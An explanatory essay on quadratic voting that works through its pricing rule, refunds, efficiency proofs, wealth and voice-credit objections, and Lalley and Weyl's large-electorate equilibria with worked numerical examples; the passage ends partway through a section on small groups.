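# Quadratic voting: how it aggregates preferences, and how asymmetric information and free-riding undermine it

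## The problem of counting how much people care, and the quadratic rule

Quadratic voting (QV) is a method of making group decisions in which people buy votes and pay the square of the number they buy. One vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Economists devised it so that a group could take account of how strongly its members feel, as well as how many are on each side. Most of the work on it is in voting theory and game theory, the study of what people do when the result depends on everyone's choices.

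Suppose five households vote on whether to close their street to cars on Sundays. Three mildly prefer to keep it open and would each pay $10 for that. The other two have small children and would each pay $40 for the closure. Under majority rule (one vote each, and the option with more votes wins), the street stays open by three votes to two, even though the closure is worth $80 in total to the two families and keeping the street open is worth only $30 in total to the other three households. All five would have been better off if the two families had paid each of the other three $15 to accept the closure, but a ballot with one vote each doesn't allow that trade.

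*Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2014) gives the example of a town where 10,000 people value a new park at $100 each and 11,000 would pay $2 each to avoid it. The majority blocks the park, and the town misses out on a net gain of $978,000.

Sometimes a different threshold would fix this. Goeree and Zhang (2016), in *One Man, One Bid*, consider a large electorate in which each voter has a 40% chance of favouring a change, and those in favour care three times as much as those against. If the status quo needed 75% of the votes to survive, the better option would win. But whoever sets the threshold has to know beforehand how much each side cares, and a person who knew that could impose the better option without a vote. Asking people how much they care doesn't solve the problem if they can exaggerate for free. Posner and Weyl recount that in ancient Sparta, men inside a nearby house, who could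 hear the assembly but not see it, judged which side had shouted louder. Shouting conveys intensity, but anyone can exaggerate by shouting louder, whereas a price on votes makes exaggeration expensive.

### The rule and the refund

Each voter picks any number of votes, fractions included, and casts them for the proposal or against it. A voter who casts v votes pays v². The organiser adds up all the votes, counting those against as negative, and the proposal passes if the total is above zero. The organiser then splits each voter's payment equally among all the other voters. With N voters, the net payment of voter i, as Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, writes it, is

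v_i² − (sum of v_j² over every other voter j) / (N − 1).

The organiser divides each voter's payment equally among the other N − 1 voters, leaving neither a surplus nor a deficit. A voter's refund depends only on what the others paid, so nobody can raise their own refund by changing how many votes they buy. In *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2015) require only these two properties and leave the exact form of the refund open.

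Suppose that each of the three mild households on the street buys one vote against the closure, and each of the two keen ones buys four votes for it. The closure wins by eight votes to three. The mild households pay $1 each and the keen ones $16 each, for a total of $35. Each mild household gets back a quarter of the $34 that the others paid, or $8.50. Its net gain is $7.50, which covers most of what it lost through the closure. Each keen household gets back a quarter of $19, or $4.75, so it pays a net $11.25 for a result it values at $40.

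The price of each additional vote rises, from $1 for the first to $3 for the second and $19 for the tenth. One person with $16 can buy four votes, while sixteen people with $1 each can buy sixteen between them. People who care more can therefore buy more votes, but many people who each care a little can still outvote one person who cares a great deal.

Quadratic voting does not require real money. *Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) describes a version in which every voter receives a stock of "voice credits" to spend over a long series of decisions. Unspent credits are valuable because voters can use them later. Goeree and Zhang observe that this fails with a single decision, because everyone would spend their whole budget on it. Credits answer the objection that rich people can afford more votes in the cash version, but the group then maximises a total measured in credits rather than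 dollars.

### The ideas behind the analysis

A voter's *value* is what that voter would pay to get one option rather than the other, positive for one side and negative for the other. A keen household on the street might have a value of +40, and a mild one on the other side −10. Much of the literature works with half this figure. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) let a voter gain u if the preferred option wins and lose u if it does not, so the full difference between the outcomes is 2u. Halving everyone's value does not change which side has the larger total.

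A decision is *efficient* if it goes to the option with the larger sum of values. In the street example, the sum is 80 − 30 = +50, so closing the street is efficient. An efficient decision isn't necessarily fair. $40 may matter less to a wealthy family than $10 does to a poor one, and a sum of dollars doesn't account for that difference. Lalley and Weyl acknowledge that other objectives are possible, and say they chose efficiency because economists have studied it most.

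*Pivotality* is the chance, as a voter sees it, that one more vote changes the outcome. It is high for a household that expects a close result and almost zero for one that expects a landslide. An extra vote is worth the voter's value multiplied by this chance. If every household on the street puts the chance at one in five, an extra vote is worth $8 to a keen household and $2 to a mild one, so under the quadratic price the keen household buys four times as many votes.

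An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no voter gains by deviating alone, given what each of them knows. The purchases on the street would not be an equilibrium if all five households knew one another's plans. Either of the keen households could buy no votes, save $16, and still win, because the other's four votes would beat the three against. Purchases like these make sense only for voters who are unsure what the total will be. In Lalley and Weyl's model, each voter knows their own value and how values are spread across the population, but not any particular neighbour's value. A strategy is then a plan for how many votes to buy at each possible value, and game theorists call an equilibrium of such strategies a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

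The keen household that buys no votes is *free-riding*. It contributes less than its side would want because others, such as its neighbour, pay for votes and everyone on that side shares the benefit of quiet Sundays.

So far, each household has known how much it values each outcome and would learn nothing about that value from what the others know. Economists call this a *private values* setting. A family that wants its children to play outside still wants that after hearing that the family opposite likes to drive. If the five households instead had to choose between two contractors to mend their shared drain, they would all want the better contractor, but none would be certain which one that was. This is a *common value* setting, where one option is better for everyone and voters have to find out which. Many real decisions mix the two, because people disagree about what they want and are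 also unsure what the options would bring.

*Asymmetric information* means that some voters know more than others about what the options will do. For example, one of the five neighbours may have inspected a drain that the first contractor mended last year. Voters in every private-values model are ignorant of their neighbours' values, but that is a different kind of ignorance. A voter may not know how the neighbours will vote and still know what a car-free Sunday is worth to their own family.

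### Measuring what a rule loses

To compare voting rules, one needs a figure for how much value each of them wastes. Lalley and Weyl use *expected inefficiency*:

EI = 1/2 − E[U · outcome] / (2 · E|U|).

Here U is the sum of all the voters' values, the outcome is +1 if the proposal passes and −1 if it fails, and E is the average over all the groups of voters that might turn up. If the decision always goes to the side with the larger total, U times the outcome always equals |U|, the absolute value of U, and EI is 0. EI is 1 if the decision always goes to the wrong side, and one half if a coin toss decides.

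Suppose there are two equally likely versions of the street. In the first, the households are as before: three at −10 and two at +40, so U is +50. In the second, the two families have older children and care much less, at +5 each, so U is −30 + 10 = −20. Majority rule keeps the street open both times, which is wrong in the first case and right in the second. The average of U times the outcome is (−50 + 20)/2 = −15, the average of |U| is (50 + 20)/2 = 35, and so

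EI = 1/2 + 15/70 ≈ 0.71.

The majority is wrong in half the cases but loses 71% of what was attainable, because more was at stake in the case it gets wrong. In general, EI is the share of wrong decisions, with each decision weighted by the size of U. Under QV, with votes proportional to values, the closure wins in the first case by eight votes to three and loses in the second by three to one, so EI is 0. The formula leaves out the payments because the refund passes them from one voter to another, and the group as a whole loses nothing.

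The example exaggerates how badly majority rule usually does. When values follow a bell curve centred on zero, so that neither side is favoured beforehand, Weyl puts the expected inefficiency of majority rule in a large electorate at about 10%. Goeree and Zhang, studying the same case, find that majority rule achieves about 80% of the best possible total. These figures describe the same loss measured from different baselines. Goeree and Zhang's baseline is a coin toss, which gains nothing on average, while the baseline for expected inefficiency is always choosing wrongly, which is twice as far from the optimum. They also find that the total loss grows with the square root of the electorate's size, so the loss per voter shrinks towards zero.

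### Where the idea came from

For a time economists doubted that any such rule could exist. Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that people could always gain by misstating how much they valued a public good, such as street lighting, which benefits everyone on the street whether or not they pay. Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, trace a solution to William Vickrey's 1961 work on auctions and Edward Clarke's 1971 proposal to tax any voter whose stated value changes the decision. The tax equals the net loss that the change causes the other voters. Under Clarke's tax, voters always do best by reporting honestly, but simply returning the revenue to them would distort their incentives, and two people can defeat the scheme by coordinating their reports.

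Theodore Groves and John Ledyard introduced quadratic prices in 1977. They wanted a method that would provide the efficient amount of a public good even though consumers are "free to misrepresent their demands", as Ledyard and Groves (1980) write in *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods*. Lalley and Weyl point out that the analysis assumed complete information, and that many other price formulas would have worked under this assumption. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser came closer to the present rule in an unpublished 1980 paper. In their scheme, each citizen divides a fixed number of points among several public goods and can raise or lower the quantity of each good by the square root of the points spent on it, so a change of three units takes nine points. The government revises the quantities and repeats the process until the citizens' changes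 cancel out. Lalley and Weyl credit Hylland and Zeckhauser with the first argument that only a quadratic price works when voters treat the price of influence as fixed.

Weyl applied the idea to yes-or-no decisions in "Quadratic Vote Buying", a paper that began to circulate in February 2012. He conjectured that the rule would be efficient in large groups, and he and the statistician Steven Lalley later proved this for private values. In July of that year, Goeree and Zhang (2012) independently proposed the same payment with the same refund in *Electoral Design*. They started from an older scheme, in which voters pay for the harm their vote is expected to do to others, and noticed that in a large electorate with no favourite this payment becomes proportional to the square of the bid. Lalley and Weyl regard that route as narrower than their own, because the older scheme's payment is nowhere near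 quadratic once one option is the favourite.

### Two claims for the rule

Supporters of QV say it aggregates both preferences and knowledge. Lalley and Weyl (2018) treat the two together. They argue that one-person-one-vote ignores how strongly citizens care and how much they know because it prevents them from giving up influence on some issues for more influence on others. But the two claims rest on different assumptions, and one is better supported than the other.

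When QV is used to aggregate preferences, the argument requires that voters know their own values and see roughly the same chance that an extra vote will change the outcome. Lalley and Weyl's proof covers large groups whose members have independent values. Weyl argues informally that QV can also aggregate knowledge. Because voters can cast any quantity of votes, they can convey more than a yes or no, so some equilibrium under QV should pool their knowledge better than any equilibrium under majority rule. But Weyl also notes that voters have to pay for their votes and may prefer to let others pay. On the street, a family needs only to know what a quiet Sunday is worth to it. When the five households choose a contractor, the neighbour who has inspected the drain has to spend money on votes that benefit all five.

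## Why the price is the square of the number of votes

On the street where five households vote about cars on Sundays, each vote is worth $8 to a keen household and $2 to a mild one, if a vote has a one-in-five chance of being pivotal. A keen household buys four votes, at $1, $3, $5 and $7, and stops there because a fifth would cost $9. A mild household buys one vote for $1 and stops because a second would cost $3.

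### What one voter buys

Write u for a voter's value and p for pivotality, and let people buy fractions of a vote. Buying v votes brings an expected gain of p·u·v and costs v², so the voter picks v to make

p·u·v − v²

as large as possible. The refund is missing because it depends only on what the others pay. One more vote always gains p·u, while its cost, the slope of v², is 2v and keeps rising. The voter buys until the two are equal:

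p·u = 2v, so v = k·u, where k = p/2.

Economists call the equation on the left the first-order condition. Completing the square gives the same answer without calculus, because p·u·v − v² equals (p·u/2)² − (v − p·u/2)². The first square does not depend on v and the second is never negative, so the voter does best by choosing v = p·u/2, which makes the second square zero. A voter with a negative value chooses a negative v, meaning votes against.

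This calculation assumes that p is the same for every vote a person buys. That can't be quite right in a group of five, because if each vote had a one-in-five chance of changing the outcome, ten votes would have a probability of 2, which is impossible. The assumption is a more reasonable approximation in a large electorate, where p is tiny and nobody buys enough votes to change it much. The calculation also assumes that the payments are too small to make anyone feel poorer.

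Lalley and Weyl call such voters price-takers, after shoppers who treat the price of bread as given. The voter buys influence, and its price is the number of votes needed to get it. If each vote has a 1-in-500 chance of changing the result, one extra percentage point of influence takes five votes. In a large group, few members can have a big chance of being decisive, so Lalley and Weyl assume a limited total supply of influence, whose price adjusts until demand equals supply. They prove that exactly one price does this, provided each additional vote costs more than the last.

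### From votes to the decision

If all voters see the same p, they all have the same k. The vote total is then

k·u₁ + k·u₂ + … + k·u_N = k × (the sum of all values).

Since k is positive, the total is above zero exactly when the sum of values is, and the decision is efficient.

The size of k affects what people pay but not who wins. If p on the street were one in 500 instead of one in five, everyone would buy a hundredth as many votes. The closure would still win, by 0.08 votes to 0.03, and the payments would fall from $35 to about a third of a cent. The rule therefore needs fractional votes. A keen household that could buy only whole votes would buy none, because the first would cost $1 and bring an expected gain of only 8 cents. Alternatively, the organiser could charge a fixed multiple of v², which would scale everyone's purchases by the same factor.

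### What goes wrong with other prices

Suppose v votes cost v^m instead, for some m greater than 1. The cost of one more vote is now m·v^(m−1), and setting that equal to the gain gives

v = (p·|u| / m)^(1/(m−1)).

Because p and m are the same for everyone, the side with the larger sum of |u|^(1/(m−1)) wins. That exponent is 1 only when m = 2.

If four voters value a proposal at +9, −2, −2 and −2, the sum is +3, so the group should accept it. Majority rule rejects it by three to one. Under QV with k = 0.1, the supporter buys 0.9 votes and the opponents buy 0.6 between them, so it passes. Under a cubic price, votes are proportional to the square roots of the values, which gives a ratio of 3 for the supporter to 3 × √2 ≈ 4.24 for the opponents. The proposal fails because the cubic price reduces the supporter's share of the votes.

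A price that rises too slowly leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose the values are +4, −2, −2 and −2. They sum to −2, so the group should reject the proposal. At m = 1.5 the exponent is 2, so votes are proportional to the squares of the values. The supporter wins by 16 to the opponents' 3 × 4 = 12. Under QV the totals are 0.4 for and 0.6 against, so the group rejects the proposal.

Every m other than 2 fails in one of these two ways. If a single voter with value A faces n voters who each value the other option at 1, the single voter should win when A is greater than n, but does win when A^r is greater than n, where r = 1/(m−1). When m is above 2, r is below 1, and for a large enough A there is a whole number n between A^r and A. The single voter should then win but loses. When m is below 2, A^r is greater than A, and if n is between them, the single voter should lose but wins. When m is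 2, A^r equals A, so the single voter wins exactly when they should.

Lalley and Weyl extend the result from powers to every smooth price that rises ever more steeply and is the same for votes on either side. To rule out a price, they construct a group in which the side with the lower total value wins. Suppose that a person who cares three times as much buys four times as many votes. If 100 of these keen people face 350 milder ones, the keen side wins by 400 votes to 350, although its total value is lower, at 300 to 350. If the keen people bought only twice as many votes, 250 mild opponents would beat them by 250 votes to 200, although the keen side's total value would be higher, at 300 to 250. Avoiding both errors in every group requires votes to be proportional to values. For this, the cost of one more vote must rise in a straight line from zero, which happens only when the price is a multiple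 of v².

The standard is strict because the price has to be right for every possible group. Many other prices are right for some groups. For example, a cubic price would also close the street on Sundays, by about 12.6 to 9.5.

### Between the keenest voter and the majority

The number of people with a value of 1 needed to balance one opponent with a value of 9 depends heavily on m.

| Price of v votes | Exponent on value | Voters with value 1 needed to balance one with value 9 |
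|---|---|---|
| v^1.1 | 10 | about 3.5 billion |
| v^1.5 | 2 | 81 |
| v² | 1 | 9 |
| v³ | 1/2 | 3 |
| v^11 | 1/10 | about 1.2 |

As m falls towards 1, the keenest voter decides alone, even if that voter cares only slightly more than the next. At m = 1.01, someone with a value of 10 buys about 38,000 times as many votes as someone with a value of 9. At m = 1 exactly, which is linear voting, the first-order condition breaks down. If each vote costs $3, a voter to whom votes are worth $4 wants as many as possible, and one to whom they are worth $2 wants none. Lalley and Weyl connect this with the usual fear about buying votes, that the most intense special interests will capture the decision. (Linear voting can look better when voters differ in what they know rather than in what they want.)

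At the other end, a very large m leads back to majority rule. At m = 100, half a vote costs practically nothing and one vote costs $1, but 1.1 votes cost nearly $14,000. Everyone with a preference therefore buys about one vote, however strong the preference is. Tideman and Plassmann see QV as an application of the principle that a process is efficient only if people bear the marginal costs of their actions. Giving each person one vote falls far short of that principle, since the first vote is free and voters can't buy a second.

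In a large society, the price need not be exactly the square of the number of votes. Eguia and Xefteris, in *Implementation by vote-buying mechanisms*, show that each person buys close to zero votes as the electorate grows, so only the shape of the price near zero matters. They measure this shape by its elasticity, which is the cost of one more vote divided by the average cost per vote, as the number of votes approaches zero. A price of v^m has an elasticity of m. A price of v² + v³ has an elasticity of 2, because the cube is negligible for small purchases, so a very large electorate would decide as it does under QV. With an elasticity of κ, the group in effect raises each person's willingness to pay to the power 1/(κ−1) and adds up the results.

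In their example, a quarter of the voters would each pay 10 to pass a proposal and the other three quarters would each pay 1 to stop it. The proposal passes if the elasticity is below about 3.1. For a nearly identical case with at least 10,000 voters, Eguia and Xefteris calculate that a quadratic price selects the option with the larger total value more than 99.9% of the time, while majority rule does so less than 0.01% of the time. A society that wanted a compromise between giving every voter equal weight and adding up their values could choose an elasticity above 2.

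### The objection from wealth

All these results are about willingness to pay, which depends on how rich people are as well as on how much they care. If b is how much a decision matters to someone's life and d is how much one more dollar matters to them, their willingness to pay is roughly b/d. A dollar usually matters less to a rich person, so the richer of two people who care equally buys more votes.

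Eguia and Xefteris estimate this effect for the United States. In 2019, a household at the 20th percentile had an income of about $28,000, and one at the 80th percentile had about $142,000. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, the richer household has about 5 times as much influence under the quadratic price. With a price of v⁴, it has 1.7 times as much, but the steeper price also makes real differences in how much people care count for less.

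The extra weight of the rich can change a decision only when rich and poor disagree. If opinions are spread the same way in both groups, it multiplies both sides alike and the result stays the same. Suppose 300 poor households favour a bus route and 100 rich ones oppose it, and the rich have five times the influence per unit of concern. If the route matters equally to every household, the concern is 300 to 100 in favour, but QV weighs it as 300 to 500 and rejects the route. Majority rule correctly approves it. If the route matters only a quarter as much to each poor household as to each rich one, the concern is 75 to 100 against. QV then correctly rejects the route, while majority rule still approves it. So on issues that divide people by wealth, neither rule is always better.

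Selling votes for dollars also raises an objection that holds even if the outcome is good. A law binds every citizen, and many people think every citizen should therefore have an equal opportunity to influence it. Under majority rule the ballot itself gives no advantage to the rich, but when votes are sold, the rules themselves give them one.

The economist Steven Landsburg replies that anyone troubled by inequality should redistribute income rather than change the voting rule. The rich get more of most things, he argues, and if a billionaire would give up a swimming pool to win a vote, while a poorer opponent would rather have the resources than the victory, both gain from the sale. He adds that the refunds would more than compensate poorer people for the elections they lose. That is doubtful in a large electorate, because when pivotality is low, payments and refunds are tiny compared with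 what is at stake. With p at one in 500, a mild household on the street would lose a Sunday worth $10 to it and get back less than a tenth of a cent.

Another remedy is to charge richer people more for the same number of votes. If the worth of a dollar to a person is inversely proportional to their wealth, a given number of votes could cost everyone the same share of their wealth. Eguia and Xefteris note that such pricing would remove the effect of wealth in theory, but doubt that it is always plausible in practice. The organiser would have to know everyone's wealth and decide how much a dollar matters to people at each level of it, which is partly an ethical judgement.

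### Equal budgets of credits

The more popular answer is to replace money with voice credits. Suppose every voter has 100 credits to spread over several issues. A voter could then cast 8 votes on one issue and 6 on another, since 8² + 6² = 100.

If credits have no other use, a voter spends them all, and a credit spent on one issue is a credit lost to the rest. The best plan makes the last credit on each issue bring the same expected gain. Calling that gain λ, the condition for issue j is

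p_j·u_j / (2·v_j) = λ, so v_j = p_j·u_j / (2λ).

This is the earlier first-order condition with λ in place of the worth of a dollar. But λ differs from person to person, because it depends on what else each of them cares about. If all issues have the same pivotality, the votes come to

v_j = √B × u_j / √(the sum of the squares of that voter's values on all the issues).

Suppose a neighbourhood votes on car-free Sundays and new street lights. Ana would pay $80 for car-free Sundays and $60 for the lights, and casts 8 votes for the first and 6 for the second. Ben would pay only $8 and $6, but casts the same votes. Carla has no preference about car-free Sundays but would pay $6 to stop the lights, and casts all 10 of her votes against them. If Ana and Carla were the only voters, the lights would lose by 10 votes to 6, although Ana would pay ten times as much to have them as Carla would to stop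 them.

Perhaps Ana is richer, in which case the credits have worked as intended. But perhaps she walks home in the dark every night and Carla just dislikes the design. Credits have the same effect in both cases. With credits, the votes people cast on an issue depend on how much they care about it relative to the other issues, so someone with a great deal at stake on every issue has no more influence overall than someone who barely cares about any of them. Votes also depend on which issues are on the list. Adding a third issue worth $240 to Ana would cut her votes on Sundays from 8 to about 3, even though her view of Sundays hadn't changed.

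The rising price still gives Ana a reason to spread her credits across issues. If each vote cost one credit, she would put all 100 on Sundays, because every vote there would bring a larger gain than a vote on the lights.

To justify using credits, Lalley and Weyl assume that each decision is small enough that a credit saved for later is worth about the same to a voter whatever happens today. They also assume that society has distributed the credits fairly, for instance equally. Under these assumptions, the proof for money applies unchanged to credits if the aim is to maximize total value, measured in credits. A critic can still reject that aim, because it counts a credit the same whether its owner gives up something important or something trivial to spend it.

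In *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) apply a fixed budget to a single election with several rival options, where the option with the highest vote total wins. A voter with 50 credits could cast 6 votes for one option, 3 against another and 1 for a third, using 46 credits. They argue that efficiency results for voting with money should carry over to fixed budgets in very large societies, because people spend so little there that even a small budget wouldn't constrain them. That reasoning applies to a cap on spending money, which people would rather keep, but not to credits that are worthless after the election.

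### Equal pivotality

Whether voters use money or credits, the result depends on them all assuming the same chance that one more vote on a given issue will change the outcome. This shared estimate can be wrong. If they all overestimate the chance tenfold, they all buy ten times as many votes and the same side wins. But if they assume different chances, each voter has a different k, and the vote total may no longer be proportional to the sum of values. In the first four-person example, the supporter with a value of +9 won by 0.9 to 0.6 when everyone put the chance at one in five. If only the supporter put it at one in ten, that supporter would buy just 0.45 votes, and the group would reject a proposal it should accept.

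Lalley and Weyl show that in equilibrium pivotality is not exactly equal across voters, even when they all reason correctly from the same information. Eguia and Xefteris prove that the differences fade away as a society grows, but only if voters' values and wealth are independent of one another. Otherwise a voter's own opinion is evidence of how others will vote, and people on opposite sides can reasonably disagree about how close the result will be.

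## What voters do in equilibrium when each knows their own value

The argument for the quadratic price assumes that every voter has some pivotality in mind and buys votes accordingly. But the chance of a tie and the number of votes people buy depend on each other, so one has to solve for both together to find out whether voters end up with nearly equal pivotality. Lalley and Weyl did this for large groups and found two quite different equilibria, one when the sides are evenly matched and one when one side is favoured.

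### The model

The values of the N voters are independent draws from one distribution. Each voter knows this distribution and their own value, and buys votes to maximise their expected gain.

Voters' values are drawn independently from a distribution everyone knows, so any two voters expect the same behaviour from the rest of the group, however much their own values differ. Their pivotalities can then differ only because they buy different numbers of votes.

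Values lie between a lowest and a highest possible figure. This limits how many votes one person buys, since nobody pays more than the decision is worth to them. A voter with a value of $100 never buys more than 10 votes. The model also requires a positive density of voters up to both ends of the range, so there is always some chance of a voter whose value is close to the limit. Lalley and Weyl call this assumption critical, because the voters at the very end of the range sometimes determine what everyone else does.

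Under plain QV, the result flips as soon as the total crosses zero. In the model, the chance that the proposal passes rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the total goes from slightly below zero to slightly above. This smoothing is mainly for mathematical convenience. A small change in votes then makes only a small change in anyone's expected gain, so calculus and a general theorem on the existence of equilibria can be applied. Lalley and Weyl also suggest practical interpretations. A recount might overturn a very close result, or a narrow winner might need support from some of the losers to get anything done.

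They look for equilibria in which all voters follow the same plan for turning values into votes, and show that every group has at least one. In any such equilibrium, voters with stronger preferences buy more votes, and everyone with a preference buys at least a tiny amount. Suppose instead that people with a value of $5 bought nothing. People with smaller values would buy nothing either, so there would be some chance that nobody else had bought any votes. A very small purchase would then be worthwhile, because its expected benefit is proportional to its size and its cost to the square of its size.

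### When the two sides are evenly matched

Suppose the average value in the distribution is zero, so neither side is the favourite. An average of exactly zero would be a coincidence, but Lalley and Weyl point out that candidates competing for office may adjust their platforms until the electorate is roughly balanced. They prove that in a large group every voter buys close to p_N votes per unit of value, where

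p_N = 1 / (2^(3/4) · √σ · (π(N − 1))^(1/4))

and σ is the standard deviation of the values. (The constant is right when a value means the full difference between the two outcomes. Lalley and Weyl print it for a voter who gains or loses u, but with those payoffs their proof gives 2^(1/4).)

With 10,001 voters and a standard deviation of $1, the last factor is (31,416)^(1/4) ≈ 13.3, and p_N is 1 / (1.68 × 13.3) ≈ 0.045. A voter with a value of $1 buys 0.045 votes for a fifth of a cent, and the whole electorate spends about $20.

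The power of one quarter comes from the way the number of votes and the chance of a tie affect each other. Suppose everyone buys k votes per dollar of value. The total is a sum of many independent purchases, so it follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about

k·σ·√N.

The chance that one more vote changes the result is the height of this curve at its centre, which is about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation. Each voter buys half their pivotality for every dollar of value, so

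k = 0.2 / (k·σ·√N), and therefore k² = 0.2 / (σ·√N).

Taking the square root turns √N into the fourth root of N, so in a group 16 times as large, each person buys half as many votes. If everyone kept buying the same number, the total would be four times as spread out and pivotality would fall to a quarter of its former level. But as people buy fewer votes, the spread shrinks and pivotality partly recovers, until votes per person and pivotality both settle at half their former levels.

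The calculation also shows why pivotality is nearly equal across voters. With 10,001 voters, the vote total has a standard deviation of about 4.5 votes. A very keen voter, with a value of $3, buys only 0.13 votes, and the height of the total's probability density changes by about 0.05% over that distance.

Small departures from proportionality could still add up over thousands of voters. Suppose one side has a few people who care a lot and the other has many who care a little. If those who care a lot all buy slightly too few votes, the total is biased against them. Much of the proof for the balanced case shows that any such bias shrinks relative to the random variation in the total, so expected inefficiency goes to zero.

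### When one option is the favourite

Suppose 10,000 voters have values distributed evenly between −$100 and +$200. The average is +$50, so the sum of values will be close to +$500,000 and the proposal should pass.

If everyone bought k votes per dollar of value, as in the balanced case, the total would average 500,000k with a standard deviation of about 8,700k. For any k, a tie would be about 58 standard deviations from the average, and its probability would have hundreds of zeros after the decimal point. Nobody would have a reason to buy more than a tiny fraction of a vote. But then the total would be close to zero, and a single opponent could overturn the result for next to nothing. Thousands of opponents would see that opportunity, so this can't be an equilibrium.

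The supporters' total has to be large enough to deter opponents. If it were 5 votes, an opponent could reverse the result for about $25, and a quarter of the electorate would be willing to pay that. If it were 20 votes, reversing the result would cost $400, which nobody would pay. A tie would again be practically impossible, and the supporters would have no reason to buy the 20 votes. The total therefore settles near 10 votes, where reversing the result costs about $100, the most it could be worth to any opponent.

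Ten votes divided by a total value of $500,000 is 0.00002 votes per dollar of value. A supporter with a value of $50 therefore buys a thousandth of a vote and pays a ten-thousandth of a cent. All 10,000 voters together normally spend about 4 cents. With 100,000 voters, each would buy a tenth as many votes, and the total would still be about 10. Lalley and Weyl prove the general result that ordinary voters buy votes in proportion to their values, in numbers of order 1/N, and that the total is very likely to be close to a constant.

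For each dollar of value, a voter buys votes equal to half the probability that one more vote would change the result. To buy even a thousandth of a vote, each voter must therefore believe that this probability is about 0.00004. Random variation among ordinary voters can't produce a probability anywhere near that large. It must come from the possibility that a single voter, whom Lalley and Weyl call an *extremist*, will buy enough votes to overturn the result.

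How likely an extremist must be follows from the first-order condition. The extremist stops buying when one more vote is worth what it costs. At 10 votes, the marginal cost is about $20 per vote. Winning is worth $100, so an extra vote must still be raising the extremist's chance of winning by about 0.2. Everyone else's votes are equally powerful if an extremist turns up, and almost powerless otherwise. For their overall pivotality to be 0.00004, an extremist must exist with a probability of about 0.00004 / 0.2 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. More generally, when the zone of uncertain outcomes around zero is narrow, the probability is roughly

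(value of the keenest possible opponent) / (average value × N),

so doubling the electorate halves it.

Ordinary voters keep buying votes because an extremist might appear, and their votes keep extremists rare by making the result expensive to reverse. If extremists became less likely, ordinary voters would buy fewer votes, reversing the result would become cheaper, and more opponents would try it. If extremists became more likely, ordinary voters would buy more votes, and reversing the result would become more expensive. When an extremist does appear, the proposal almost certainly fails, even though it is worth half a million dollars to the group.

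Taken literally, this equilibrium is hard to believe. If the chance that anyone is an extremist is one in 5,000, the chance for each individual is one in 50 million, so only people whose values are within about 0.0006 cents of −$100 would act as extremists. Someone at −$99 would buy 0.002 votes, while someone just beyond the threshold would buy 10. Real people don't know their own values that precisely. The more believable part of the result is that a favourite can't win with almost no votes, because a keen opponent would notice how little it would cost to outvote them.

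An equilibrium can exist without extremists if the zone of uncertain outcomes is wide enough. The vote total can then settle at the zone's upper edge, where an extra vote still has a slight effect, so ordinary voters have a reason to buy votes even without fear of an extremist.

QV also isn't always better than majority rule here. Two thirds of the voters in the example favour the proposal, so with 10,000 voters majority rule is practically certain to pass it, while QV fails about one time in 5,000. QV does better when the side with the larger total value is in the minority, because it still fails only when the voters include an extremist.

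### What Lalley and Weyl proved

Lalley and Weyl proved that expected inefficiency goes to zero as the group grows, in both the balanced and the unbalanced case. The result holds for every equilibrium in which all voters follow the same plan, so it doesn't matter which of these the group reaches. It doesn't cover equilibria in which voters with the same value behave differently, for instance because one has a reputation for buying many votes.

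How fast the inefficiency disappears is less settled. In a summary of the working paper, Lalley and Weyl report a proof that it generally falls in proportion to 1/N. The main theorems in the January 2018 text establish only that it falls to zero. For the unbalanced case with extremists, that text also shows that an extremist exists with a probability of order 1/N. Nearly all the mistakes come from extremists, so the inefficiency in this case falls at the same rate.

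For the balanced case, Lalley and Weyl conjecture that expected inefficiency is approximately

μ₃² / (16·σ⁶·N),

where μ₃, the average of the cubed values, measures how lopsided the distribution is. For a strongly lopsided distribution with μ₃ = 2σ³, and 10,001 voters, this comes to 0.0025%. Majority rule wastes about 10% when values follow a bell curve centred on zero. If values are perfectly symmetric, μ₃ is zero and the formula predicts no inefficiency at this order, though smaller errors could remain.

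Lalley and Weyl also conjecture, but haven't proved, that a large group has essentially only one equilibrium. The only exception they expect involves a voter at the threshold between ordinary voters and extremists, who is indifferent between buying very few votes and buying enough to reverse the result. There are technically two equilibria, which differ only in what this voter does.

### When some people care enormously

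The proofs assume a ceiling on values. In reality, a few people may care thousands of times as much as the average person, especially if values rise with wealth. Economists often model such a distribution with a Pareto tail, in which the share of people with values above x is proportional to 1/x^α. A smaller α means that more people have very high values.

If voters' values have no upper limit, a larger electorate is likely to contain a more extreme opponent. Ordinary voters have to buy more votes to deter that person, and they do so only if extremists succeed often enough to make the extra votes worthwhile.

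The earlier formula for the chance of an extremist gives the rate. Let W be the value at which an opponent becomes willing to reverse the result. Ordinary voters buy enough votes to deter weaker opponents only if the chance of an extremist is proportional to W/N. But the chance that at least one of N people has a value beyond W is proportional to N/W^α. Setting these equal makes W grow in proportion to N^(2/(α+1)), so the chance of an extremist, and with it the inefficiency, falls in proportion to

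N^(−(α−1)/(α+1)).

Weyl obtains the same rate. As α grows without limit, the exponent approaches −1, which is the rate for bounded values.

| Tail of the distribution of values | How inefficiency falls with N | Effect of 100 times as many voters |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 1/N | 100 times smaller |
| α = 3 | 1/√N | 10 times smaller |
| α = 1.5 | 1/N^(1/5) | 2.5 times smaller |

For the top of the US income distribution, Lalley and Weyl treat 3 as a high estimate of α and 1.5 as the most extreme one. If values were as unequal as incomes with α at 1.5, QV would still become efficient as the number of voters grew, but going from 10,000 voters to a million would remove only about 60% of the waste. The formula is also less certain than the theorems for bounded values because, as Weyl acknowledges, his analysis relies on conjectures about the form of the equilibrium that other researchers have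 proved only in similar settings.

### Small groups

On the street with five voters, a single household isn't a negligible part of the electorate, so the large-group theorems are of little use there. Some cases with two voters can be solved exactly.

If the distribution of values is symmetric around zero, QV with two voters always makes the efficient choice. A supporter and an opponent who care equally face the same odds, so they buy the same number of votes, and a voter who cares more buys more. If the two disagree, the one who cares more therefore wins, even if votes aren't proportional to values. With three voters, this ordering isn't enough, because two mild voters may together need to outvote a keen one.

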